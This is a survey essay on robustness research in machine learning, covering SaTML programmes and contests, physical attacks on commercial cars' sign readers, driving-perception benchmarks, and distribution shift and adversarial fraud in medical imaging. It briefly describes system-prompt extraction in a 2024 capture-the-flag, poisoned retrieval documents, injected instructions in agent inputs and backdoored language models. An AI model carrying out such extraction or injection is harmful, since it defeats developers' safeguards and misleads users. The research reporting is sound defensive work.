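SaTML has grown, but without submission totals it is unclear whether it attracted more submissions or accepted a larger share of them. It is still small compared with NDSS, which accepted 265 papers for 2026, according to the NDSS Symposium.

### What the programmes contain

The counts below use the titles in dblp's *SaTML 2023* and dblp's *SaTML 2024*, two pages of a computer-science bibliography, and the talks on the opening day in 2026. They leave out 2025. Each paper counts once, under these rules:

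- A paper goes under language models if its title names them, whatever else it covers. Image-text models such as CLIP count as vision.
- Vision robustness covers adversarial examples, adversarial training, certified robustness, network verification and unfamiliar data, provided the title names images or no particular kind of data. Attacks on graphs, tables or learned controllers therefore fall outside it.
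- Privacy includes attacks that recover private data and methods that combine people's data without revealing it.
- Poisoning means tampering with a model before its use, including backdoors.

For 2026 the abstracts settled unclear titles.

| Subject | 2023 (40 papers) | 2024 (34 papers) | Opening day of 2026 (21 talks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision robustness | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Privacy | 11 | 11 | 2 |
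| Poisoning and backdoors | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Language models | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Everything else, including fairness and auditing | 15 | 10 | 9 |

Somebody else applying the same rules might classify two or three papers in each column differently. The last column is also a weak sample because organisers group talks by subject, so a day with few privacy papers may precede a day full of them. The first column is unsurprising because the conference opened ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, too soon for authors to have responded to it.

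Image robustness was never SaTML's main subject, even in 2023. A quarter of that year's papers were on the topic, slightly fewer than on privacy. They included a recipe for training robust vision transformers, attacks that transfer between models, and certificates for naturally shifted images. In 2024 the topic shrank by half and its focus shifted. One paper attacked models that outline objects in an image, two dealt with image-text models, and two discussed how to design and evaluate attacks by someone who can only query a classifier. No paper that year had a title mentioning a new way to train a robust image classifier.

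Talks on the opening day of the 2026 conference returned to some older questions. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang reduced the number of extra images that adversarial training needs by choosing those close to the boundary between classes. They reported nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled data and about a quarter of the computing time. Their method addresses the expense that had kept most people from competing for the CIFAR-10 record. Another talk presented a verification scheme that tries quick, loose methods first and uses slow ones only for cases those leave unresolved. A third was about telling bird species, dog breeds or aircraft apart from similar ones that were absent from the training data.

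In their talk that day, Yao and Juarez applied the old method to "fingerprint" detectors, which use the traces each image generator leaves in its pictures to work out which generator made a picture. They attacked 14 of these detectors by altering the pictures. Attacks that removed the traces often succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and more than 50% of the time with limited access. The mathematics is familiar from earlier attacks that made classifiers label a cat as guacamole, but anyone passing off a generated picture as a photograph has a clear motive to use these new ones.

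Some researchers also moved to language models. Prateek Mittal co-wrote the 2023 recipe for robust vision transformers, and in 2026 he co-wrote a defence for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, among which an attacker may plant a few false ones. The defence splits the documents into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers, so a false document can corrupt only its own group's answer. For some questions, this gives a provable lower bound on answer quality. David Wagner, who co-wrote *Obfuscated Gradients*, also co-wrote that paper and another from the same day on removing malicious instructions from the data that a language-model agent reads.

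### The competitions

SaTML also runs contests, whose results the organisers present at the conference. In one 2024 contest, the organisers hid a secret string in a language model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Teams first built defences to stop the model revealing the string, then tried to extract the strings behind other teams' defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* reports that attackers got past every defence at least once. That is what one would expect from the history of image defences, although here the attackers could write to the model in ordinary language.

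SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for 2026:

- finding manipulated language-model summaries of texts about space, and hidden triggers in models that forecast spacecraft telemetry, in a project funded by the European Space Agency;
- removing backdoors from language models without access to their training data;
- attacking and defending AI agents in settings modelled on published software vulnerabilities;
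- extracting private information from a database that is supposed to give out only safe totals.

Florian Tramèr, known for his work on adversarial examples, helped organise the database contest. None of the four contests involves image classification. Between 2024 and 2026, the language-model contests also shifted from what a chatbot can be persuaded to say to what an agent can do, and to tampering with models before anyone uses them.

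### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The first SaTML also published the sharpest statement of the security side's complaint, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". In it, a team of six from industry and universities, led by Giovanni Apruzzese, argued that attackers who get past machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that companies have sensibly not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. One of their three case studies from practice concerned phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, apparently through tricks as crude as blurring or cropping a company's logo. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to build an attack.

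The argument is strongest for systems that reveal little to attackers, such as network intrusion detectors. Their weights are not public, and they aren't built to answer queries from outsiders. Their input features also depend on one another. An intruder who wants to change the average packet size, for example, has to change the number of bytes or packets, which the detector probably also measures. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) lists these obstacles and concludes that most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources and bring little benefit in this field. On this view, the practical threat comes from changes to network traffic that require no knowledge of the model.

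The first of two replies is that gradients make the attack easier but aren't necessary. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses GCG, the search method behind the 2023 attack on chatbots. GCG uses the gradient to pick out promising changes, tries many of them and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick the changes at random and otherwise do the same, but would need more tries. This is an assumption about attackers, not something observed, and the attacker would still need a way to measure whether a change helped. Needing more tries can also be a serious obstacle when any failed attempt may get an account suspended.

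The other reply is that the research studied bounded changes to pixels as a scientific simplification, a small problem with a clear measure of success. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence also has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Today's attackers may not use gradients only because blurring a logo still works. If detectors learn to handle blurred logos, the next easiest method may be to search for changes that fool them.

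I find Apruzzese and colleagues convincing about present attackers, though evasions nobody notices leave no evidence. The appeal to simplification is also fair, but a simplification is useful when its solutions carry over to the full problem. After a decade of work on the ℓp ball, robust training still does little against stickers on a sign or fog. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue for basing threat models on cost, which is what a company would want to know. Researchers later extended the argument to actual products by testing commercial traffic-sign systems in cars.

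A 2026 SaTML talk by Frankart and colleagues, on detecting fraud in payments on the Ethereum blockchain, suggests a way to satisfy both camps. A fraudster can change the numbers a detector calculates only by making real payments, which cost money and change many of those numbers at once. Frankart and colleagues used gradients to find a promising direction in which to change the numbers, then searched without gradients for valid payments that would move them that way. Against one kind of detector, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with two or three payments, at negligible cost compared with the proceeds. Against another kind, it failed 85.2% of the time. The study identifies who would attack, why, and what it would cost, though nobody has shown that fraudsters do this.

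### A small place for vision

SaTML's record suggests that image robustness research was partly absorbed into newer topics. It stayed on the programme, with about as many papers in one day of 2026 as in the whole of 2024, and some of those papers study the same questions as in 2018. But the newer image papers concern image-text models, segmentation and the origin of generated pictures, and language models took over the contests and a growing share of the talks. The four security conferences seem to have changed in a similar way, since NDSS accepted work on jailbreaks for 2026 and the 2025 workshop at CCS opened with a keynote on AI agents. SaTML is too small to show what happened to the field as a whole. Waseda University's continuation of Carlini's list has 2,806 papers from the year to September 2026, and all 123 posters in Munich would have been less than 5% of that number even if every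 one had been about adversarial examples.

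## Perception in cars and aircraft

A car that brakes or steers for itself has to find vehicles, people and traffic signs in its sensor data. All such cars use cameras or radar, and some add lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A mistake can cause a collision, which the company has to answer for and which may lead a regulator to order a recall. Mistakes by a CIFAR-10 classifier had no comparable consequences, which is probably the main reason researchers kept working on vision robustness for driving after attention moved to language models.

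Security researchers study malicious changes, such as altered signs, printed patches, and signals that jam a sensor or feed it false readings. Vision and robotics researchers study ordinary shifts, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens, or a dead camera.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. An image classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The same stickers therefore worked across changing distances, angles and light, even though the printer could not reproduce every colour.

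The result showed that attacks could work in the physical world, but under easier conditions than an attack on a car would face. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves and knew all the weights. The classifiers also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, a task called detection. They did not test detectors, and cited experiments in which altered signs had failed to fool the detectors of the time.

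Researchers soon reported attacks that worked on commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign reader under real driving conditions. Other groups reported success against a commercial vehicle in 2022 and 2024, but each tested only one model, and one group didn't name the model.

### Four cars on a parking roof

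In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test of such attacks on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (a Tesla, a Toyota, a Nissan, a Mazda and a Hyundai) without saying which four they tested.

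Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with their advice. Outsiders cannot inspect a carmaker's software, so Wang's team used transfer attacks, computing each pattern against two public detectors and hoping it would also work on the car. They then drove each car past the altered signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons.

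Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. These five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two public detectors gave 30 combinations, each tested three times. The cars read every unaltered sign correctly. The attack worked all three times in two combinations and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models in the original papers.

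| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Success per video frame, academic detector, full access | Estimated success if the car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| A 2019 attack | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| A 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Both successful attacks were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, which was more vulnerable than academic models. Wang and colleagues notified the manufacturer. The attack with the best published record failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

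Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Why the attacks transferred poorly

Some cars keep a detected sign and its position in memory until they have passed that position. Academic tests had overlooked this design feature, and the last column of the table depends on it. Wang and colleagues parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment.

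Hiding a sign is much harder when a single detection is enough for the car to register it. Suppose a car has *m* separate opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds with probability *x* at each. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed every time, which has probability *x*^*m*. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. With *x* = 50% and five opportunities, the first attack works about 3% of the time and the second about 97%. Most earlier researchers had averaged success over video frames and would have reported 50% for both.

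Memory explains only part of the gap between attack results in papers and on commercial cars, since the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack and the only car on which two attacks worked did remember them. The public detectors may also have been poor stand-ins for the carmakers' networks. The test speed matters too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so on a real road it would have fewer opportunities to detect the sign, and hiding the sign might work more often than it did on the roof.

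By the same reasoning, false signs are a greater worry than hidden ones. For the 2019 attack, Wang and colleagues estimate that against detectors the attacker cannot inspect, hiding a sign works 12.4% of the time and creating a false one works 64.2% of the time. These estimates combine results from academic detectors with the memory formula, since the drives tested only hiding. The study also doesn't show that anyone would carry out these attacks, and a vandal can already hide a stop sign from both cars and people by covering it with a bag.

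### Rain, darkness and missing sensors

The benchmarks for ordinary shift developed from ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same idea to detectors, including those for street scenes, and found severe drops in performance. Later benchmarks moved to three dimensions, because driving requires knowing where an object is and how fast it is moving as well as what it is.

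*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tests 33 models that combine images from several cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. Three of the models also use lidar. The paper's benchmark, RoboBEV, corrupts the validation images of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in eight ways, each at three strengths. Four corruptions imitate brightness, darkness, fog and snow, two imitate blur and coarse colour, and two remove whole cameras or random frames.

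The usual measure is the nuScenes detection score. Half of it is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false detections. The other half measures how accurately it estimates their position, size, direction, speed and attributes. Xie and colleagues report the share of its normal score that each model keeps. The table covers four of the camera-only models, and its third column is the normal score multiplied by the average share kept.

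| Model | Normal score | Average score under corruption | Share kept in fog | In darkness | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 92.6% | 66.0% | 45.3% |
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 | 71.4% | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 | 83.3% | 48.8% | 25.6% |
| BEVerse (tiny version) | 46.7 | 22.7 | 59.6% | 12.7% | 13.8% |

Sparse4D scored 12 points higher than DETR3D on normal images but no higher on corrupted ones. Across all the models, those that scored better on normal images tended to score better on corrupted ones, as the ImageNet studies had found for classifiers, but a carmaker couldn't rely on this trend to choose between two particular models. SOLOFusion had the best score under corruption. It uses a long history of frames, which helps when the current frame is poor.

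Distance estimates also became less accurate. One model's average error rose from 28% of the true distance on normal images to 42% in snow and to nearly 50% when cameras or frames were missing.

Lidar greatly improves detection, but models that combine it with cameras can rely on it too heavily. BEVFusion, which uses both kinds of sensor, had an mAP of 68.5% with everything working and 62.5% with the cameras blacked out. When Xie and colleagues kept only the lidar points from a 90-degree wedge in front of the car, its mAP fell to 7.9%, a loss of 89%. Another combined model lost 95%. A version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone reached 35.6%, so the combined model, which always had lidar during training, had not learned to use much of the information in the camera images.

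These are simulations, and software fog only approximates real fog. Results are also hard to compare because two benchmarks share the name nuScenes-C. RoboBEV's version corrupts camera images. The other, by Dong and others (2023), has 27 types of corruption for cameras and lidar, according to *RoboFusion* (2024). On that second kind of test, *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an mAP of 74.9 without corruption and an average of 68.5 with it. The model has lidar, and many of the corruptions affect only one sensor, so the small loss doesn't mean that the field has solved the problem in the table above.

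Researchers are still publishing new methods. *SB-BEVFusion* (May 2026) handles a missing or corrupted camera or lidar, and *Repair Before You Fuse* (September 2026) repairs corrupted sensor data inside an existing detector without retraining the rest of it.

### Competitions in 2024 and 2025

The RoboBEV team also ran a public competition, described in *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024). It registered 140 teams from 93 institutions in 11 countries, which made nearly a thousand submissions. The organisers used 18 camera corruptions and three kinds of lidar failure, and banned teams from training on similar corruptions. In the main detection track, the baseline model scored 22.8 and the winner 52.1. Kong and colleagues call this a 56% improvement because they divided the gain by the winner's score, but the winner scored more than twice as high as the baseline.

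The winning teams mostly combined varied training images, information from earlier frames, and large networks pretrained on other images. This agrees with the evidence from CLIP that varied data does more for robustness than special training objectives. Progress was uneven. In the track on predicting which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, the winner scored 22.3 and the runner-up 10.3, against a baseline of 8.7. The final tables list only 29 entries over the five tracks, some from the same teams, so the number of serious competitors was probably well below 140.

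The next edition, in 2025, had a similar turnout but covered a wider range of subjects. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 143 teams from 85 institutions in 16 countries. Only two of the five tracks were mainly about cars. One tested lidar detectors on sensor positions they had not been trained on, and the other tested vision-language models on questions about corrupted driving images. The remaining three tracks dealt with drones, indoor robots, and detectors moved from cars to other machines.

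### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, carmakers' long-standing standard for faults, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. But a network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards of this kind. Under it, a manufacturer defines what the system should do and where, looks for situations that make it dangerous, reduces those dangers, and uses tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument has to cover situations that nobody listed in advance. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under a separate cybersecurity standard.

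A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its manufacturer designs it for. A manufacturer can exclude fog, but the car then has to detect when it has entered fog and hand over control or stop. This is a harder version of out-of-distribution detection, because fog thickens gradually.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning in road vehicles, covering safety requirements for the learned component, the quality of training and test data, the evidence for a safety argument, and monitoring after release. Neither it nor ISO 21448 sets a pass mark, such as a minimum detection score in snow. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) write in *Lost in Fog* that ISO 21448 and guidelines from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, "mandate" robustness within the design domain. That is too strong, because an ISO standard binds a company only if a law, a regulator or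 a contract adopts it, and NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The standards still matter, because a manufacturer that ignored them would have trouble defending itself after a crash.

Aviation authorities have traditionally been stricter, requiring developers to trace every line of critical software back to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed guidance on "learning assurance", which bases much of the assurance on the process that produced the network. A developer has to show that the training data covers the design domain, and that the trained network generalises to new data, stays stable under small changes, copes with adverse conditions, and behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

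EASA accepts formal verification as one possible source of this evidence. In 2023 it studied the idea with the aerospace company Collins, using a network that estimates how long a part will last. Such a network suits verification because engineers can write down what it should do. For example, a worse sensor reading should not lengthen the predicted life. The same is true of ACAS Xu. Nobody can write a formula that separates all pictures with a runway from all those without one, so for a camera that looks for runways, a verifier can prove only that the answer is stable around pictures somebody has already labelled. Formal proof therefore has a clear role for small networks with measured inputs and a supporting role for vision.

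### Driving models that use language

Many researchers now want one large model, called a vision-language-action model, to take camera images, describe the road in text and plan the car's path. Most safety tests for these models reuse corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), for example, reports an average path error of 0.39 metres on clean images and at most 0.47 in fog, snow or rain. In severe darkness, the error rose to 0.88 metres and the collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.32%.

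Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested the company's Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded drives with added noise, fog and changes of brightness. The model predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and gives a short reason, such as slowing for the car ahead. The points were on average 2.00 metres from the car's actual path on clean images and 2.30 metres under the strongest noise. The reasons were much less stable, with wording that changed in 52.7% of cases under the strongest noise and in 18.1% under noise too mild to have a measurable effect on accuracy.

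When the reason changed, the path also moved much more, by 21.8 metres compared with 4.1. The formula appears to combine the deviations at all 64 points into one length, which would make these distances look large next to the average error of about 2 metres. Dividing by √64 gives typical deviations of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point, which is still a fivefold difference. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest monitoring the stated reasons as a warning sign. Their measurement compares the reason given for a corrupted image with the reason for the clean version, but a car driving through fog has no clean version to compare. A practical monitor would need a substitute, perhaps the reasons from a moment earlier.

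*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about driving scenes, with glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears added to the images. The corruptions barely changed accuracy on questions from French driving-theory tests. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, answered 55.8% correctly on clean images and 56.4% under glare. On questions about the objects in a scene, its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%.

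A steady score on the theory test is weak evidence of robustness because each question has only two to four possible answers, and a model can often guess from the wording and general knowledge of driving. An earlier benchmark, DriveBench, found that such models rely heavily on the text when the image is poor. The questions about objects are a better test because answering them requires the image.

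On the same questions, the gap between Qwen's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 under glare. Accuracy fell by about as much as the gap widened, so the model was apparently just as confident under glare. This may be worse than the lost accuracy for a car that must decide when to hand over control. Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the image. It raised the accuracy of a newer Alpamayo model by 7.4 points on the theory test but lowered it by 4.1 points on questions about distances and headings.

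Researchers have tested newer driving models against adversarial attacks less often than against image corruptions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj left gradient-based attacks for later because they considered them largely academic, whereas fog is routine. They do cite earlier work that misled driving models with such attacks. Nobody seems to have repeated the rooftop experiment with a car that runs a vision-language-action model. Such a model reads text, so an attacker might need only a sign with words on it instead of a computed pattern.

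Research on ordinary shifts in driving has stabilized at a healthy size. Its two competitions each drew about 140 teams, though the 2025 competition reached that number by including other robots, and new methods and benchmarks appeared throughout 2026. The tests are now being applied to vision-language models with little change, mostly by researchers who already worked in this area. Shaoyuan Xie, for instance, co-wrote RoboBEV and the study of commercial sign readers and helped to organise both competitions. The evidence on malicious changes is thinner. In the most careful study, published attacks failed against products in 28 of 30 combinations tested, and the 2026 work on driving models discussed here concentrates on weather and sensors.

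## Medical imaging

Software that reads X-rays, tissue slides or photographs of the eye can miss a disease or report one that isn't there. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorised a program to diagnose from images without a doctor's input. Researchers worried that a dishonest doctor or insurer might alter images to change a payment, and that a program trained at one hospital might do badly at another. Differences between hospitals became the main problem because they affect anyone who installs software developed elsewhere.

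### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran what they believed was the first test of whether networks that classify X-rays work at hospitals they weren't trained on. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and held out some patients for testing. They measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a network scores an X-ray with signs of pneumonia higher than one without.

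| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 on their combined test data to 0.815 in Indiana. But when Zech and colleagues tested it on each training hospital separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both lower than in Indiana. The 0.931 therefore overstated how well it performed within either hospital.

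That figure was so high because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital. Signs of it appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pair a random image with pneumonia and a random image without it, the one with pneumonia scores higher about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test images.

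A network can use this trick only if it can tell the hospitals apart, which proved easy. A network trained for the purpose recognised 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that the other clues came from subtle differences in equipment, image processing or compression.

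To test whether the networks used the hospital as a clue, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the training sets were designed to differ only in each hospital's pneumonia rate.

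A network can learn misleading clues even when a hospital trains it only on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department to help predict pneumonia. Some misleading clues exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It would then pass a test at a new hospital but still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

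The Indiana results are less certain than the others because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The pooled network's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and neither network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital. The hospitals also labelled images differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

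### Newer tests across sites and years

A classifier's performance can also fall over time at the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a later set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022. Zech and colleagues found a similar drop when they moved a network from Mount Sinai to the NIH. Shenouda and colleagues retrained and fine-tuned the network on the newer set, and also split the original data in 200 different ways to see how much the AUC depended on the split.

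*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the comparison to four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. Researchers train a model on each collection and test it on all four, which gives four internal results and twelve external ones. They choose the threshold for a positive diagnosis on the training collection and keep it fixed. This is closer to real use than the 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who reset the threshold for each test set so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. A hospital could do that only if it already had its own labelled images. The 2025 study also uses only images in which the X-rays pass from back to front, because the direction of the X-rays is a known source of distribution shift.

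The external test in a 2026 competition was harder to interpret. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compares results on Spanish images with results on a small set from the NIH. The organisers chose the NIH images by searching reports for likely cases and having radiologists confirm them, so the set was not a random sample. Their measure, average precision, also depends on how common a disease is. Random guessing scores about 0.01 if 1% of patients have the disease and about 0.30 if 30% do, so a higher score on the NIH set may only mean that more of its patients are ill. The organisers warn against concluding that external data is easier, which suggests that at least some scores were higher there.

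Developers of medical imaging tools now treat external validation, or testing on data from other sources, as part of their work. *MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for designing models that outline organs or lesions, recommends it whenever the data suggest that scanners, staining or patients will vary. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines whether maps of the image regions that most influenced a classifier's answer can warn of errors. Doctors need such a warning because an out-of-distribution score could flag an unfamiliar scanner without showing whether the diagnosis is wrong.

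### Foundation models and image-text models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. For chest X-rays, the main robustness test is still how well the model does on another hospital's images. The 2026 competition adds rare diseases and "zero-shot" classification, in which a model must recognise findings it had no labelled examples of. Zero-shot classification suits image-text models like CLIP, which can compare an X-ray with the name of a disease.

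Pretraining makes the results harder to interpret, though. Researchers often use the public chest X-ray collections for both training and testing, so a foundation model may already have been trained on images from the "external" hospital. Tests on sketches and blurred photographs have the same problem with models trained on web pictures. Private images from a hospital that has released no data would make a cleaner test, but other researchers couldn't repeat it.

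Few tests of general image-text models use medical images, so they provide little evidence about robustness in medical imaging. Language models add another risk because false medical claims, as well as unfamiliar images, can cause errors. Han, Nebelung and colleagues studied this risk for text in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024).

### The attacker with a bill to send

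Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues made the best case that medicine should worry about attackers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They argued from financial incentives, citing an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. American insurers often require a test result before they pay for a procedure, and the researchers expected insurers to start requiring confirmation from an algorithm. Finlayson and other co-authors brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* in 2019.

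The main example is a dermatologist who earns a fee for each operation. If the insurer's software must confirm that a mole looks malignant, the dermatologist can add a computed pattern to the photograph so that the software classifies the mole as malignant. If the dermatologist chooses borderline moles, the fraud is very hard to prove, because experts would disagree about them anyway. An insurer could alter images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery. A drug company could make tumours in a trial appear to shrink.

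Submitting a photograph of somebody else's melanoma would be simpler than making an adversarial change to the patient's own image. Software could detect the substitution by comparing the photograph with the patient's earlier ones, because images of skin, eyes and chests are nearly as individual as fingerprints. An adversarial change could pass this check because it leaves those personal features in place. Medical images are also easier to attack than road signs, because hospitals take them at standard angles and exposures.

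Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers of their own, which detected diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They used PGD, the attack used in adversarial training, and a patch computed to work on any image. For the "transfer" rows below, they computed the attacks on a separately trained network of the same design.

| Classifier's accuracy | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
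|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, full access | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, and it shows that covering part of the image does little damage unless an attacker has computed the patch. A doctor could stick a computed patch on the camera lens, and no check for later tampering with the file would detect it.

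The transfer results probably overstate the danger to a commercial product, because the attacker's network had the same design as the target. Published attacks on traffic signs also transferred well between academic models but mostly failed on real cars. However, most successful medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few public ImageNet networks, so an attacker had a fair chance of guessing the design.

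Later studies widened the range of attacks. *Jekyll* (2021) proposes visible changes that could mislead the doctor as well as the model, so a human check would not be a sufficient defence. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) also studied both human readers and a diagnostic model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changing a single pixel was enough to create adversarial images for nearly every type of medical image tested.

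None of these studies reports a real attack. A later review of attacks in ophthalmology, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, still uses Finlayson's hypothetical example to illustrate the danger. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary image. But dishonest doctors also have easier methods. Many choose the billing codes that pay most, a practice called upcoding, which Finlayson and colleagues say is arguably an adversarial attack on the payment system. By that broad definition, real attacks are common and do not require gradients. Dishonest doctors would have more reason to use computed adversarial images only if insurers let software decide what they pay for.

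### What regulators ask for

The FDA deals with shift partly by making it easier to update a device. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the changes it covers without a new application each time. According to *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and their likely impact. A company selling a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals and release the new version only if its AUC stays above a stated minimum at every site.

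The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release. Neither document is legally binding. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Manufacturers still face indirect pressure to follow the guidance because the FDA decides whether they can sell their devices.

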